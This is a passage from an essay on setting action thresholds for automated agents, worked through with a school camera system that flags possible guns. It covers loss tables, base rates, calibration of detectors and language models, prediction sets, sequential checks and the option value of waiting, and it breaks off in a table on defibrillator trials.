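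The mistake doesn't change the bank's decisions, because it adds 1 to both entries in the column for good customers. With either table, the bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default exceeds one in six. But the mistake does distort the totals, which matters to anyone using them to judge the system's performance. Mixing starting points *within* a column is more dangerous, because it changes *H* or *G*. The school would do this if it recorded the harm still expected after an alert but entered zero for the police call because the call "went well".

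Another mistake is double counting. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. A new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment should prevent, so a careless analyst counts it once in the probability and again in the losses. At the school, *p* is the probability that the object is a gun, not that someone will fire it. The losses in the "gun" column should be averages that already include people who bring a gun to a school but never shoot. A designer who also lowers *p* because most of these people don't shoot counts that fact twice.

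One table may not fit every case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent. The formula gives a different threshold for each size of payment. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4 percent. An agent that deletes files could likewise vary its threshold according to whether a backup exists. At the school, locking the doors at lunchtime, when half the pupils are outside, may do more harm than locking them during a lesson.

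Designers can roughly check a calculated threshold against what experienced people do. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have rarely used the threshold model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on. One explanation is that people don't decide by minimizing expected loss. Another is that the calculations left out something doctors and patients care about. If a school's security staff find a threshold ridiculous, the designer should look for a missing loss before concluding that the staff are irrational.

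### Whose losses count

Medicine has a fairly good answer to this question, because the patient usually bears the harms of both the treatment and the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harms of treatment by how much the patient minds them. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of new clots. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take the drug if their risk of a clot is above 2.5 percent. For a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold is 5 percent.

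That answer doesn't apply to the school, because a false alarm there harms the pupil with the umbrella, while the protection goes to everyone else in the building. Asking the other pupils' parents how many false alarms are acceptable would leave out the person those alarms harm most.

An organization that fills in the table alone may count mainly its own costs. Suppose the school counts staff time and embarrassment but not the fear and danger to the pupil, and enters 5 instead of 50 for an unnecessary police call. Calling the police then has a lower cost than locking the doors whether or not there is a gun, so the agent would never choose to lock the doors. It would go straight from alerting staff to calling armed police at a probability of 4/184, or 2.2 percent. About 45 of every 46 calls made at that threshold would send armed officers to someone harmless.

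It helps to ask pupils, parents, staff and local police separately for their trade-offs and to compare the resulting thresholds. Averaging the answers would hide any disagreement, which someone accountable for the school ought to settle openly.

### If a cost is wrong by a factor of ten

Invented or elicited losses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the school has misjudged all the losses in the "gun" column relative to those in the "harmless" column:

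| Step | Original table | Gun losses 10 times higher | Gun losses 10 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | 0.12% | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| Lock the doors | 6.0% | 0.64% | 39% |
| Call armed police | 50% | 9.1% | 91% |

Changing the gun losses by a factor of ten moves low thresholds by nearly the same factor, and moves a threshold of 50 percent to 9 or 91 percent. For an object with a 20 percent chance of being a gun, the agent would lock the doors under the original table, call armed police if the gun losses were ten times higher, and only alert staff if they were ten times lower. At 95 percent, it would call armed police in all three cases. The designer can run the calculation with high and low estimates, then focus on estimating more carefully the losses that change the action.

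Correcting an error in a single loss can also make a level useless. If the loss from an unnecessary alert is 10 instead of 1, because staff panic, then locking the doors is no worse than alerting staff when the object is harmless and much better when it is a gun. The agent should then skip the alert and go straight from logging to locking when the probability of a gun reaches 10/950, or about 1 percent.

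A wrong threshold does the most harm when it triggers the wrong response at a probability far from the correct threshold. Suppose the original table is correct but the agent calls the police whenever the probability is at least 9.1 percent. At 45 percent, calling the police has an expected loss of 36.5, only slightly more than the 32.5 for locking the doors. At 10 percent, the expected loss is 47 for calling the police and 15 for locking the doors. It is therefore worth debating a tenfold error in the estimated losses, but not worth spending much time on small ones.

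### The objection from rights

Many people would reject the method even if every number in the table were right. Expected loss adds up harms to different people, so a big enough benefit to some can outweigh any harm to others. If the gun losses were a hundred times higher, the threshold for calling armed police would fall to 40/4,040, or about 1 percent. In borderline cases, officers would then confront roughly 99 harmless people for every one with a gun. Objectors would argue that a pupil who has done nothing wrong has a right not to have weapons pointed at them on such weak grounds, however great the danger from other people.

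Criminal law seems to support the objection. It puts the burden of proof on the accuser and tolerates many wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A defender of expected loss can read this as a loss table in which convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The threshold for conviction is then a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 percent.

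Treating one error as ten times as bad as another doesn't necessarily make it ten times as rare. Suppose a court considers convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, and so convicts only when guilt is at least 91 percent likely. If 100 defendants are each 95 percent likely to be guilty and another 100 are each 20 percent likely, the court will convict the first group and acquit the second. On average, it will convict five innocent people and free 20 guilty ones, a ratio of four to one. The ratio depends on the mix of cases, so a court that wants to free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts can't set its threshold from the costs alone.

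Courts also care what kind of evidence a probability is based on. If 95 percent of the people in a stadium had sneaked in without paying, few would think it fair to fine a randomly chosen spectator, even though the probability of guilt is above Blackstone's threshold. Similarly, if the camera agent based its estimate of *p* partly on a pupil's race or clothes, it could unfairly lock the doors over one pupil's umbrella and ignore another's. The threshold formula can't prevent this, because it doesn't take into account how *p* was estimated.

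Proportionality raises a further difficulty, because it caps what officers may do to each person, whereas the formula compares only totals.

The usual reply is that a designer can add limits as constraints. The agent still minimizes expected loss, among the permitted actions. The school could forbid police calls below a 90 percent probability, whatever threshold the table implies. It could also leave an action out altogether, or prohibit the use of race in estimating *p*, even if that made the estimate less accurate.

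Raising the loss for an unnecessary police call from 50 to 370 produces the same 90 percent threshold as the constraint, but that threshold still depends on the other losses. If the school later decides that the gun losses should be ten times higher, the threshold drops to 47 percent, while a constraint stays at 90 percent until someone deliberately changes it. The school therefore needs the constraint if the pupil's protection is supposed to hold regardless of how frightened the school becomes.

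A constraint can increase the expected loss. In the loss table, at a probability of 70 percent, the 90 percent rule makes the agent lock the doors, with an expected loss of 45, when calling the police would have an expected loss of 29. The extra loss of 16 falls on people who are mostly innocent too, the pupils whom a gunman might shoot. Supporters of the constraint have to hold that sending armed officers to a harmless child is worse than failing to prevent an equal harm by someone else. Many people do believe that, but the parents of wrongly suspected children and the parents of pupils at risk should both be told that the rule depends on it.

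A constraint doesn't remove the need for probabilities either. A rule against ever risking an innocent person's life would forbid calling the police even when a rifle is clearly visible, because it might be a replica. Once the school allows some risk, it has to decide how much, and choosing 90 percent over 85 or 95 will be as hard to defend as any number in the loss table. For alerts, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time, the loss table is enough. For calls that bring armed police, the school should also set a minimum probability and record who chose it and why.

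## Turning a detector's score into a usable probability

The school's thresholds apply to *p*, the probability that the object is a gun, but the detector only outputs a score. To convert the score to *p*, the agent needs to know how often the detector errs and how often guns appear at the entrance.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose one scene in a million contains a gun. The detector flags 95 percent of the scenes that contain one, and it also flags one harmless scene in 10,000. In a million scenes it will flag, on average, 0.95 scenes with a gun and 100 without. The probability that a flagged scene contains a gun is therefore

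0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.94%

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the strength of the evidence. The resulting probability is above the 0.12 percent threshold for alerting staff but well below the 6.0 percent threshold for locking the doors, so the agent should alert staff and take no stronger action. Staff will check about 105 harmless objects for every gun, which is well within the limit for alerts implied by the loss table.

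The same calculation in odds shows how much better the detector would have to be. It flags 95 percent of scenes with a gun and 0.01 percent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a gun by 9,500. Those odds start at one to a million, so after a flag they are still more than 100 to 1 against. With the same detection rate, a flag would justify locking the doors only if the detector flagged fewer than one in about 68,000 harmless scenes, and calling armed police only if it flagged no more than about one in a million.

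Suppose the manufacturer tests the detector on a set of images, half of which show guns. On that set, 99.99 percent of flags would be correct. A score of 0.9 might also be calibrated there, meaning that nine in ten images with that score show guns. Such a score is nine times as common among guns as among harmless objects, which is much weaker evidence than the school's flag. At the school entrance, it would correspond to a probability of about nine in a million, so reading it as 90 percent would overstate the probability by a factor of 100,000.

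The base rate is itself a guess, and an error of a factor of ten in either direction changes what the agent should do about a flag:

| Scenes that contain a gun | Probability of a gun after a flag | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.095% | Log it |
| 1 in a million | 0.94% | Alert staff |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.7% | Lock the doors |

Figures from real schools show a similar pattern. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes an official investigation of Omnilert, the system behind the Maryland false alarm. The software allegedly gave that alarm a 90 percent probability. The company's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools over two years required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same flags, fewer than one initial flag in 2,500 required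 notifying the police. The rest weren't all detector errors, because some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that an intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate, because nearly everything it examines is harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still doesn't clearly understand how low that rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They preferred to have analysts sift through the false alarms than to tighten the detector and miss attacks. That is sensible when the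 only response is to have someone look, as at the school's level 1.

### Measuring calibration

A designer can check calibration only over many cases with known outcomes. To draw a reliability curve, the designer groups the cases by stated probability and plots the fraction of each group that turned out to be true against the group's average stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If only 60 of 100 cases rated at 90 percent turn out to be true, that group's point falls below the line, and the detector is overconfident in that range.

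Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Simeone (2026) objects in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of groups. This could be a serious problem at the school. With ten groups of equal width, the first runs from 0 to 10 percent and contains the thresholds for both alerting staff and locking the doors. Errors large enough to change the response could cancel out within that group.

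A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, if one scene in a million contained a gun, a detector that gave every scene a probability of one in a million would be perfectly calibrated but would never detect a gun.

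The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A detector gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an event has a 70 percent chance, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100 percent gives 0.30. But the score is nearly useless for rare events when averaged over all scenes. A detector that rated every school scene at zero would get an almost perfect 0.000001 while catching nothing. The school should look at the score for flagged scenes separately.

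Even then it will have too few guns to learn from, since recording ten would take about ten million scenes. It is more practical to estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary footage, the detection rate from staged tests with replicas, and a rough base rate from records of weapons found in schools, then combine them with Bayes' rule. The estimated detection rate will probably be too high, because an actor holding up a replica is easier to spot than a pupil with a pistol half under a coat.

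### Repairing a score

A designer can often correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the detector, by fitting an adjustment to cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a single fitted number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so 90 percent becomes 75 percent. Platt scaling also fits a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down. The school needs that shift because temperature scaling leaves a score of 50 percent unchanged, however rare guns are.

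Other methods assume less about the shape of the error. Histogram binning, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists alongside these two, groups similar scores and replaces each score with the observed frequency of positive cases in its group. Isotonic regression fits a step function whose only restriction is that a higher score never receives a lower probability. It can correct errors that a two-number formula can't, but it needs more data. If the data contain few guns, the probability for the highest scores may depend on two or three images.

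The correction doesn't have to be perfect at every score. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers an agent that knows its forecasts are only partly calibrated and wants the best worst-case result given that knowledge. The agent's best policy is to treat the forecasts as correct if they pass one test for each available action. Roughly, each test requires the forecasts to be right on average across the cases that trigger that action. The school would have four such tests, one for each response level, which is far less to check than a whole curve.

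All of these corrections can fail when conditions change. Simeone distinguishes a change in how common each situation is from a change in the evidence that each situation produces. If only the base rate changes, the agent can adjust the odds by the same factor. A change in the evidence is harder to handle. Suppose that on rainy days, when everyone carries an umbrella, the detector flags one harmless scene in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The probability of a gun after a flag falls to 0.095 percent, below the threshold for alerting anyone, but the score stays the same. The problem won't show up in the old calibration data, so someone has to label new scenes.

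### How well models state their own confidence

Many agents have no detector. Their designers instead prompt a language model to give its confidence as a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence without learning how often those people are right. It also cites evidence that models' self-assessments get worse in unfamiliar conditions.

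Small models are poorly calibrated even in familiar settings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were correct. Larger models vary. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25 percent confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models.

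Agents doing long tasks seem to be much more overconfident than the best models answering quiz questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked agents built on the same models to estimate the probability that each solution worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73 percent, but 35 percent of its solutions worked. The figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models have appeared since, so these gaps may have changed, but a designer shouldn't assume they have closed.

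Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Platt scaling brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, but it doesn't change how the estimates rank the solutions. If someone picked one working and one failed solution at random, GPT's original estimate would be higher for the working one only 58 percent of the time. A designer using the scaled estimates would know to expect about a third of the solutions to work but would have little idea which ones.

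Training can improve the estimates themselves. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a whole task, not just the correctness of its latest step. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent recognized which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Its confidence may therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over than for stopping a task that has started to go wrong.

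*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that tools such as web search can make agents more overconfident, either because having tools leads them to overestimate their abilities or because they trust the results blindly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, which is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this information substantially reduced the calibration error, but only designers with access to the model's internals can do this.

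### A remembered address

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address a user gave it sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. Nothing has contradicted the address. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so no score attached to the memory alone can determine the right action in both.

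They also show that checking isn't always the right response to high stakes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the address is out of date, and a check gives the right answer nine times in ten. If the check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to 1.2 percent. If the check contradicts it, the chance rises to 50 percent. Now count the cost of not sending the parcel as 1:

- If a lost parcel costs less than 2, the agent should send it whatever the check finds, so checking is pointless.
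- If a lost parcel costs more than 82, even a confirmed address is too risky, so the agent should decline without checking.
- In between, the result could change the decision, and checking is worthwhile if it is cheap enough.

The software that Wang and colleagues built combines a memory's recorded confidence with other features, such as the memory's age and source, to estimate the chance that the memory is wrong, rather than using the confidence directly as a probability. It then calibrates the estimate by Platt scaling, isotonic regression or a related method. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.319 to 0.082. In a simulated environment with deliberately outdated memories, the software let no harmful action through, whereas an agent that always went ahead caused harm in 67 percent of cases. But the software approved an action in only 44 percent of cases, and harm still occurred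 in 7 percent of runs when Wang and colleagues also counted the agent's own planning mistakes.

In a second environment, using a simplified version of the software that was recalibrated but not retrained, it let harmful actions through in 7.9 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for always going ahead. This improvement is much smaller than in the first environment, as one would expect if calibration doesn't transfer well between environments.

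### Noise and ambiguity

Two scenes can have the same probability of containing a gun for different reasons. In the first, the image is blurred, and a sharper one would settle the question. This uncertainty is noise, which more data reduces. In the second, the camera has a perfect view of a replica pistol. More frames would not help because the uncertainty comes from ambiguity: the object fits two descriptions, and the school may never have decided whether "gun" includes replicas.

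More data reduces noise only if it adds new information. If the detector flagged two frames, an agent that treated them as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 9,500 twice, arrive at a 98.9 percent probability of a gun, and call armed police. But if both frames show the same umbrella at the same angle, the second adds almost nothing to the first, and a view from another camera would add more.

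A shortage of labeled cases is another source of uncertainty. If the 95 percent detection rate comes from 20 staged tests, running 2,000 would make the estimate more reliable, though it wouldn't make any particular image clearer. Simeone distinguishes this uncertainty from what remains for a given observation even when the agent knows all the relevant frequencies.

When a category is ambiguous, people have to decide what it covers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research showing that uncertainty estimates can get worse when a question has several valid answers. It isn't clear what "60 percent gun" would mean for a replica in plain view. Camera images often don't show whether a gun can fire, so the school would do better to give replicas their own column in the loss table than to define the category as weapons that can fire. The detector would then estimate three probabilities, one for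 each column. The loss from calling armed police over a replica may well be higher than over an umbrella, because officers are more likely to shoot at someone holding something that looks like a gun.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

Sometimes the probability can only be given as a range. Simeone gives a general formula by which 100 labeled cases determine the probability of one of two outcomes to within about 15 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and 10,000 cases to within about 1.5. The formula is conservative, but an agent whose lowest threshold is 0.12 percent will still struggle to get a precise enough estimate from data alone.

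One approach is to calculate the expected loss of each action across the whole range and choose the action with the smallest worst case. Suppose the school believes only that the base rate lies between one in 10 million and one in 100,000, so that a flag means a probability between 0.095 and 8.7 percent:

| Action | Expected loss at 0.095% | Expected loss at 8.7% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
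| Log it | 0.9 | 86.8 | 72.4 |
| Alert staff | 1.2 | 18.3 | 3.9 |
| Lock the doors | 10.0 | 14.3 | 9.1 |
| Call armed police | 50.0 | 47.4 | 49.0 |

Locking the doors has the smallest worst case, 14.3. It is a less extreme response than calling the police, which the earlier minimax rule always chose, but the pessimistic end of the range still determines the answer. The last column offers an alternative based on regret, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available at the same probability. Alerting staff has the smallest maximum regret, and it seems the better choice for the school because it comes close to the best action throughout the range. The worst-case rule makes more sense when the pessimistic end is a serious possibility and one bad outcome would be intolerable.

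### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of categories instead of a probability. The basic method works as follows:

1. Take cases with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each one, record how poorly the model rated the true answer, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. Find the cutoff that about 95 percent of these values fall below.
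4. For a new case, include every answer whose value is below the cutoff.

The resulting set contains the true answer at least 95 percent of the time on average, however bad the model's probabilities are, though a bad model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Changes in conditions, such as a new camera or a rainy week, can violate this requirement.

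*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) examines who should use such sets. Calibrated probabilities are the right choice for someone who wants the best average result. The paper proves that someone who instead wants the best result they can guarantee with, say, 95 percent probability loses nothing by using a well-designed prediction set and choosing the action with the best worst case inside it. It also gives a method for building the sets around the decision-maker's own valuation of outcomes.

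They tested it on chest X-rays, with values from 0 to 10 for each combination of illness and treatment. If a patient's set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", doing nothing is worth 10 if the patient is healthy and 0 if not, while further testing is worth 4 or 8. The rule chooses further testing, a middle response level, because it has the best worst case of the four available actions. The agent makes this choice without relying on a precise probability.

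A policy that maximized average value chose to do nothing for over 60 percent of the patients who had COVID-19. The cautious policy reduced that to under 10 percent and lowered average value by less than 5 percent. I think a defender of expected loss would be partly right to blame the table, which should have given leaving those patients untreated a value far below 0 if it was so bad. But that fix depends on someone having noticed the problem beforehand.

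The ordinary guarantee is nearly useless for rare threats. If the school's agent put only "harmless" in the set for every scene, the set would be correct for 999,999 scenes in a million. The agent would easily meet a 95 percent guarantee while missing every gun. If the agent instead included both categories whenever it was unsure, the worst-case rule would call armed police each time, as the minimax rule did. The school would need a separate guarantee for scenes that contain guns, and a middle action that is acceptable whichever category is true.

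An average guarantee can also hide mistakes in the most severe action. If one response in a hundred is a police call, all of those calls could be wrong while 95 percent of responses were still safe. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately among the cases that lead to each action. On the same kind of X-ray data, their method was the only one tested that met the 5 percent error limit for every action, though its guaranteed value was slightly lower than the earlier method's.

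Their guarantee still holds for rare actions, but the method may have to be far more cautious than the 5 percent limit requires. The formula that bounds this excess caution divides the number of actions by the number of calibration cases expected to lead to the given action. If the school's agent would call the police in one scene in a million, a million labeled scenes would be expected to supply only one such case, and the bound would place no limit on the excess caution.

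## Deciding whether to act now, look again or wait

Once the agent has a probability, it can act immediately or try to improve the estimate first. After a single flag, when the probability of a gun is 0.94 percent, the best immediate response is to alert staff, but the agent could first ask a person to look at the video. The value of information is how much looking again before acting reduces the expected loss. Looking again is worthwhile when that value exceeds the loss from looking, including any harm that happens in the meantime.

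### What a second look is worth

When the probability of a gun is 0.94 percent, alerting staff has an expected loss of 2.87 units. Most of this loss, 1.88 units, comes from the chance that there is a gun and an alert is not enough.

In a million scenes, the detector flags an average of 0.95 guns and 100 harmless objects. If a reviewer confirms 95 percent of the guns and mistakenly confirms 2 percent of the harmless objects, that leaves about 0.90 guns and 2 harmless objects. A confirmed object therefore has a 31 percent chance (0.90/2.90) of being a gun.

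| Reviewer's answer | How often | Probability of a gun | Best response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 2.9% | 31% | Lock the doors | 25.5 |
| No gun | 97.1% | 0.05% | Log it | 0.48 |

The expected loss with the check is about 1.2 units, weighting each of the reviewer's answers by how often it comes. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by about 1.7 units, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer's time and the delay together add less than that. Even a perfect reviewer would reduce the loss by only 2.7 units at this stage, because some loss remains when the police are called to a real gun.

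Roughly half the gain comes from sparing staff needless alerts, and the rest from locking the doors when there is a gun. But with the check, one flagged gun in 20 now gets no response, because the reviewer fails to recognize it and the agent only logs it.

As with the remembered address, the reviewer's answer can change the response only in a middle range, here when the probability is between about 0.003 and 95 percent. Above 95 percent, calling armed police is the best choice under the loss table even if the reviewer sees no gun, so the agent shouldn't ask.

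Delay does harm only if the gun is real, which has a probability of 0.94 percent. If waiting for the reviewer adds *D* units to the loss in that case, it adds 0.0094 × *D* to the expected loss. Ignoring the reviewer's time, waiting has a lower expected loss than a plain alert as long as *D* is below about 177.

That comparison overstates the case for waiting, because the agent can alert staff and ask the reviewer at the same time. If it then locks the doors if the reviewer confirms a gun and otherwise leaves the alert in place, the expected loss is about 1.8, which is 0.6 more than the expected loss from waiting if the delay were harmless. The agent should therefore alert staff without waiting for the reviewer whenever the delay would add more than about 60 units to the loss from a real gun.

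### Two people looking at one picture

The school has to measure the reviewers' error rate on objects the detector has flagged, because those are the only objects they would see. Harmless objects that the detector mistakes for guns probably look more like guns than most umbrellas do, so the error rate could be higher than 2 percent. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20 percent of these objects, a confirmation would raise the probability of a gun to only 4.3 percent, which is too low to justify locking the doors.

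If a second reviewer with the same error rates also saw a gun, the probability would rise from 31 to 96 percent. That is enough to call armed police, even if the school has set a 90 percent minimum. If the second reviewer saw no gun, the probability would fall to about 2 percent, and the agent should go back to alerting staff.

This calculation requires the two answers to be independent given what the object is. If the object is an umbrella, for example, the second reviewer must be no more likely to make a particular mistake when the first reviewer has made it.

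Two people viewing the same still image fail this condition, as do two frames from the same angle. If an umbrella handle looks like a barrel in that image, it will probably look like one to both people. Suppose that, among objects the first reviewer has confirmed as guns, the second confirms 99 percent of the real guns and 80 percent of the harmless objects. The second confirmation raises the probability of a gun from 31 percent to only 36 percent. An agent that assumed the two reviews were independent would compute 96 percent and call armed police, and in nearly two-thirds of these cases there would be no gun.

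A report from someone at the entrance would be a better second check. The second reviewer should also answer before hearing what the first one thought.

### When to stop looking

An agent that can ask for one check can usually ask for another, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Wald developed such a rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and factories used it to inspect goods without testing a fixed number from every batch. A companion article, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), describes the method as collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator decides beforehand what risk of each error is acceptable.

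For a choice between "gun" and "harmless", the test works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and of misses, β.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. After each observation, multiply it by how many times more likely that observation is with a gun than without one.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stop and treat the object as a gun.
4. If it falls to β/(1 − α), stop and treat the object as harmless.
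5. Otherwise, make another observation.

Suppose the school accepts 1 percent false alarms and 10 percent misses among flagged objects. The upper boundary is then 90 and the lower one about 0.1. Each confirmation multiplies the ratio by 95/2, or 47.5, and each "no gun" multiplies it by 5/98, or about 0.05. If the first reviewer says "no gun", the ratio falls below the lower boundary and the matter is settled. If the first reviewer confirms, the agent needs a second review. Another confirmation takes the ratio past the upper boundary, but a "no gun" brings it to about 2.4, and the agent needs a third review.

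A harmless object takes 1.06 reviews on average and a gun takes 2. Nearly everything the detector flags is harmless, so always asking two reviewers would take almost twice as many reviews. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential probability ratio test.

The school shouldn't copy the test exactly. The test's error limits don't account for the base rate, so a 1 percent limit would allow about one false alarm for every real gun at this school, or ten if guns were ten times rarer. The school can correct this by combining the ratio with the base rate and stopping when the resulting probability reaches a threshold derived from its loss table. The test also assumes that observations are independent, which isn't true when reviewers look at the same still image.

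A harder problem is that the test counts observations but doesn't account for what happens between them. A batch of goods can wait in the factory while an inspector takes another sample, but at the school, someone may be walking through the door while the agent checks again. Often the most useful thing the agent can do is take a mild action and keep checking, but the test allows only two actions, and both end the checking.

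### Keeping options open

A separate argument for holding back applies to irreversible actions. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry independently considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development is permanent. They found that ordinary cost-benefit calculations are biased towards developing because they leave out what the owner might learn by waiting.

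*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. The owner chooses whether to develop in the first period and learns the true benefits at the start of the second. Development cannot be undone, so only an owner who waited can use that information to decide whether to develop.

Suppose that in the second period a developed valley will be worth 10, and a preserved one will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. An owner who waits to learn the value of preservation will develop if it is 0 and preserve if it is 18, for an average result of (10 + 18)/2 = 14. Developing immediately gives 10 in the second period, so the option value of waiting is 4. The owner should develop immediately only if doing so earns at least 4 more in the first period than waiting would. A planner who replaces the uncertain value with its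 average misses the option value, because they compare 10 with 9 and see no reason to wait.

In general terms, the option value is the expected value of the better choice minus the better of the two expected values:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

This option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher also shows that it is formally the same as the value of postponing an irreversible investment, such as building a factory before the price of its product is known. In both cases, postponing is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn something and can still act on it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that the option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

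The argument for waiting depends on the decision-maker learning something in the meantime. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies the opposite situation, in which the decision-maker learns something only by making the irreversible commitment, and the argument for waiting can disappear. For example, if the suspected gun is inside a closed bag that only a police officer will open, another minute of video doesn't help.

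Option value favors whichever action leaves more useful choices open, so I don't think it is a general argument for doing less. Calling armed police is hard to reverse, but so is a death they might have prevented. Pollution raises the same issue, because both the money spent on controls and an unprotected ecosystem may be lost for good. At the school, the action that leaves more useful choices open may well be locking the doors, which keeps a gunman out and which staff can reverse if the object is an umbrella.

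Suppose the loss table assigns 3 units instead of 10 to locking when the object is harmless, because staff lift the lock promptly. The extra loss compared with an alert is then 2 instead of 9, and the threshold for locking falls from 9/149, or 6.0 percent, to 2/142, or 1.4 percent. The school would accept 70 unnecessary lockdowns for each needed one, up from about 16. The threshold for calling armed police rises slightly, from 50 to 54 percent, because locking has become a better alternative.

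These figures assume that the cancellation always arrives. If it arrives only half the time, the average cost of an unnecessary lockdown is 6.5 and the threshold is 5.5/145.5, or 3.8 percent. If a designer enters 3 only because the doors can be unlocked quickly, the system will lock them on evidence that is too weak. The school can hold drills to measure how often and how fast staff lift the lock.

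### Defibrillators that wait

Evidence about automatic systems that wait is fairly rare, but some comes from medicine. An implantable defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms without human approval. It can do nothing, send a burst of rapid pacing pulses, or give a shock. Sometimes it mistakes a fast but harmless rhythm for a dangerous one, and doctors call the resulting treatment inappropriate. An inappropriate shock hurts and may itself disturb the heart's rhythm.

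Doctors long assumed that implantable defibrillators had to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they knew this caused more inappropriate shocks but thought that delay would let patients deteriorate or die.

The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested that assumption. It randomized 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device and followed them for 1.4 years on average:

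| Programming | When the device began treatment | Patients given inappropriate therapy | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
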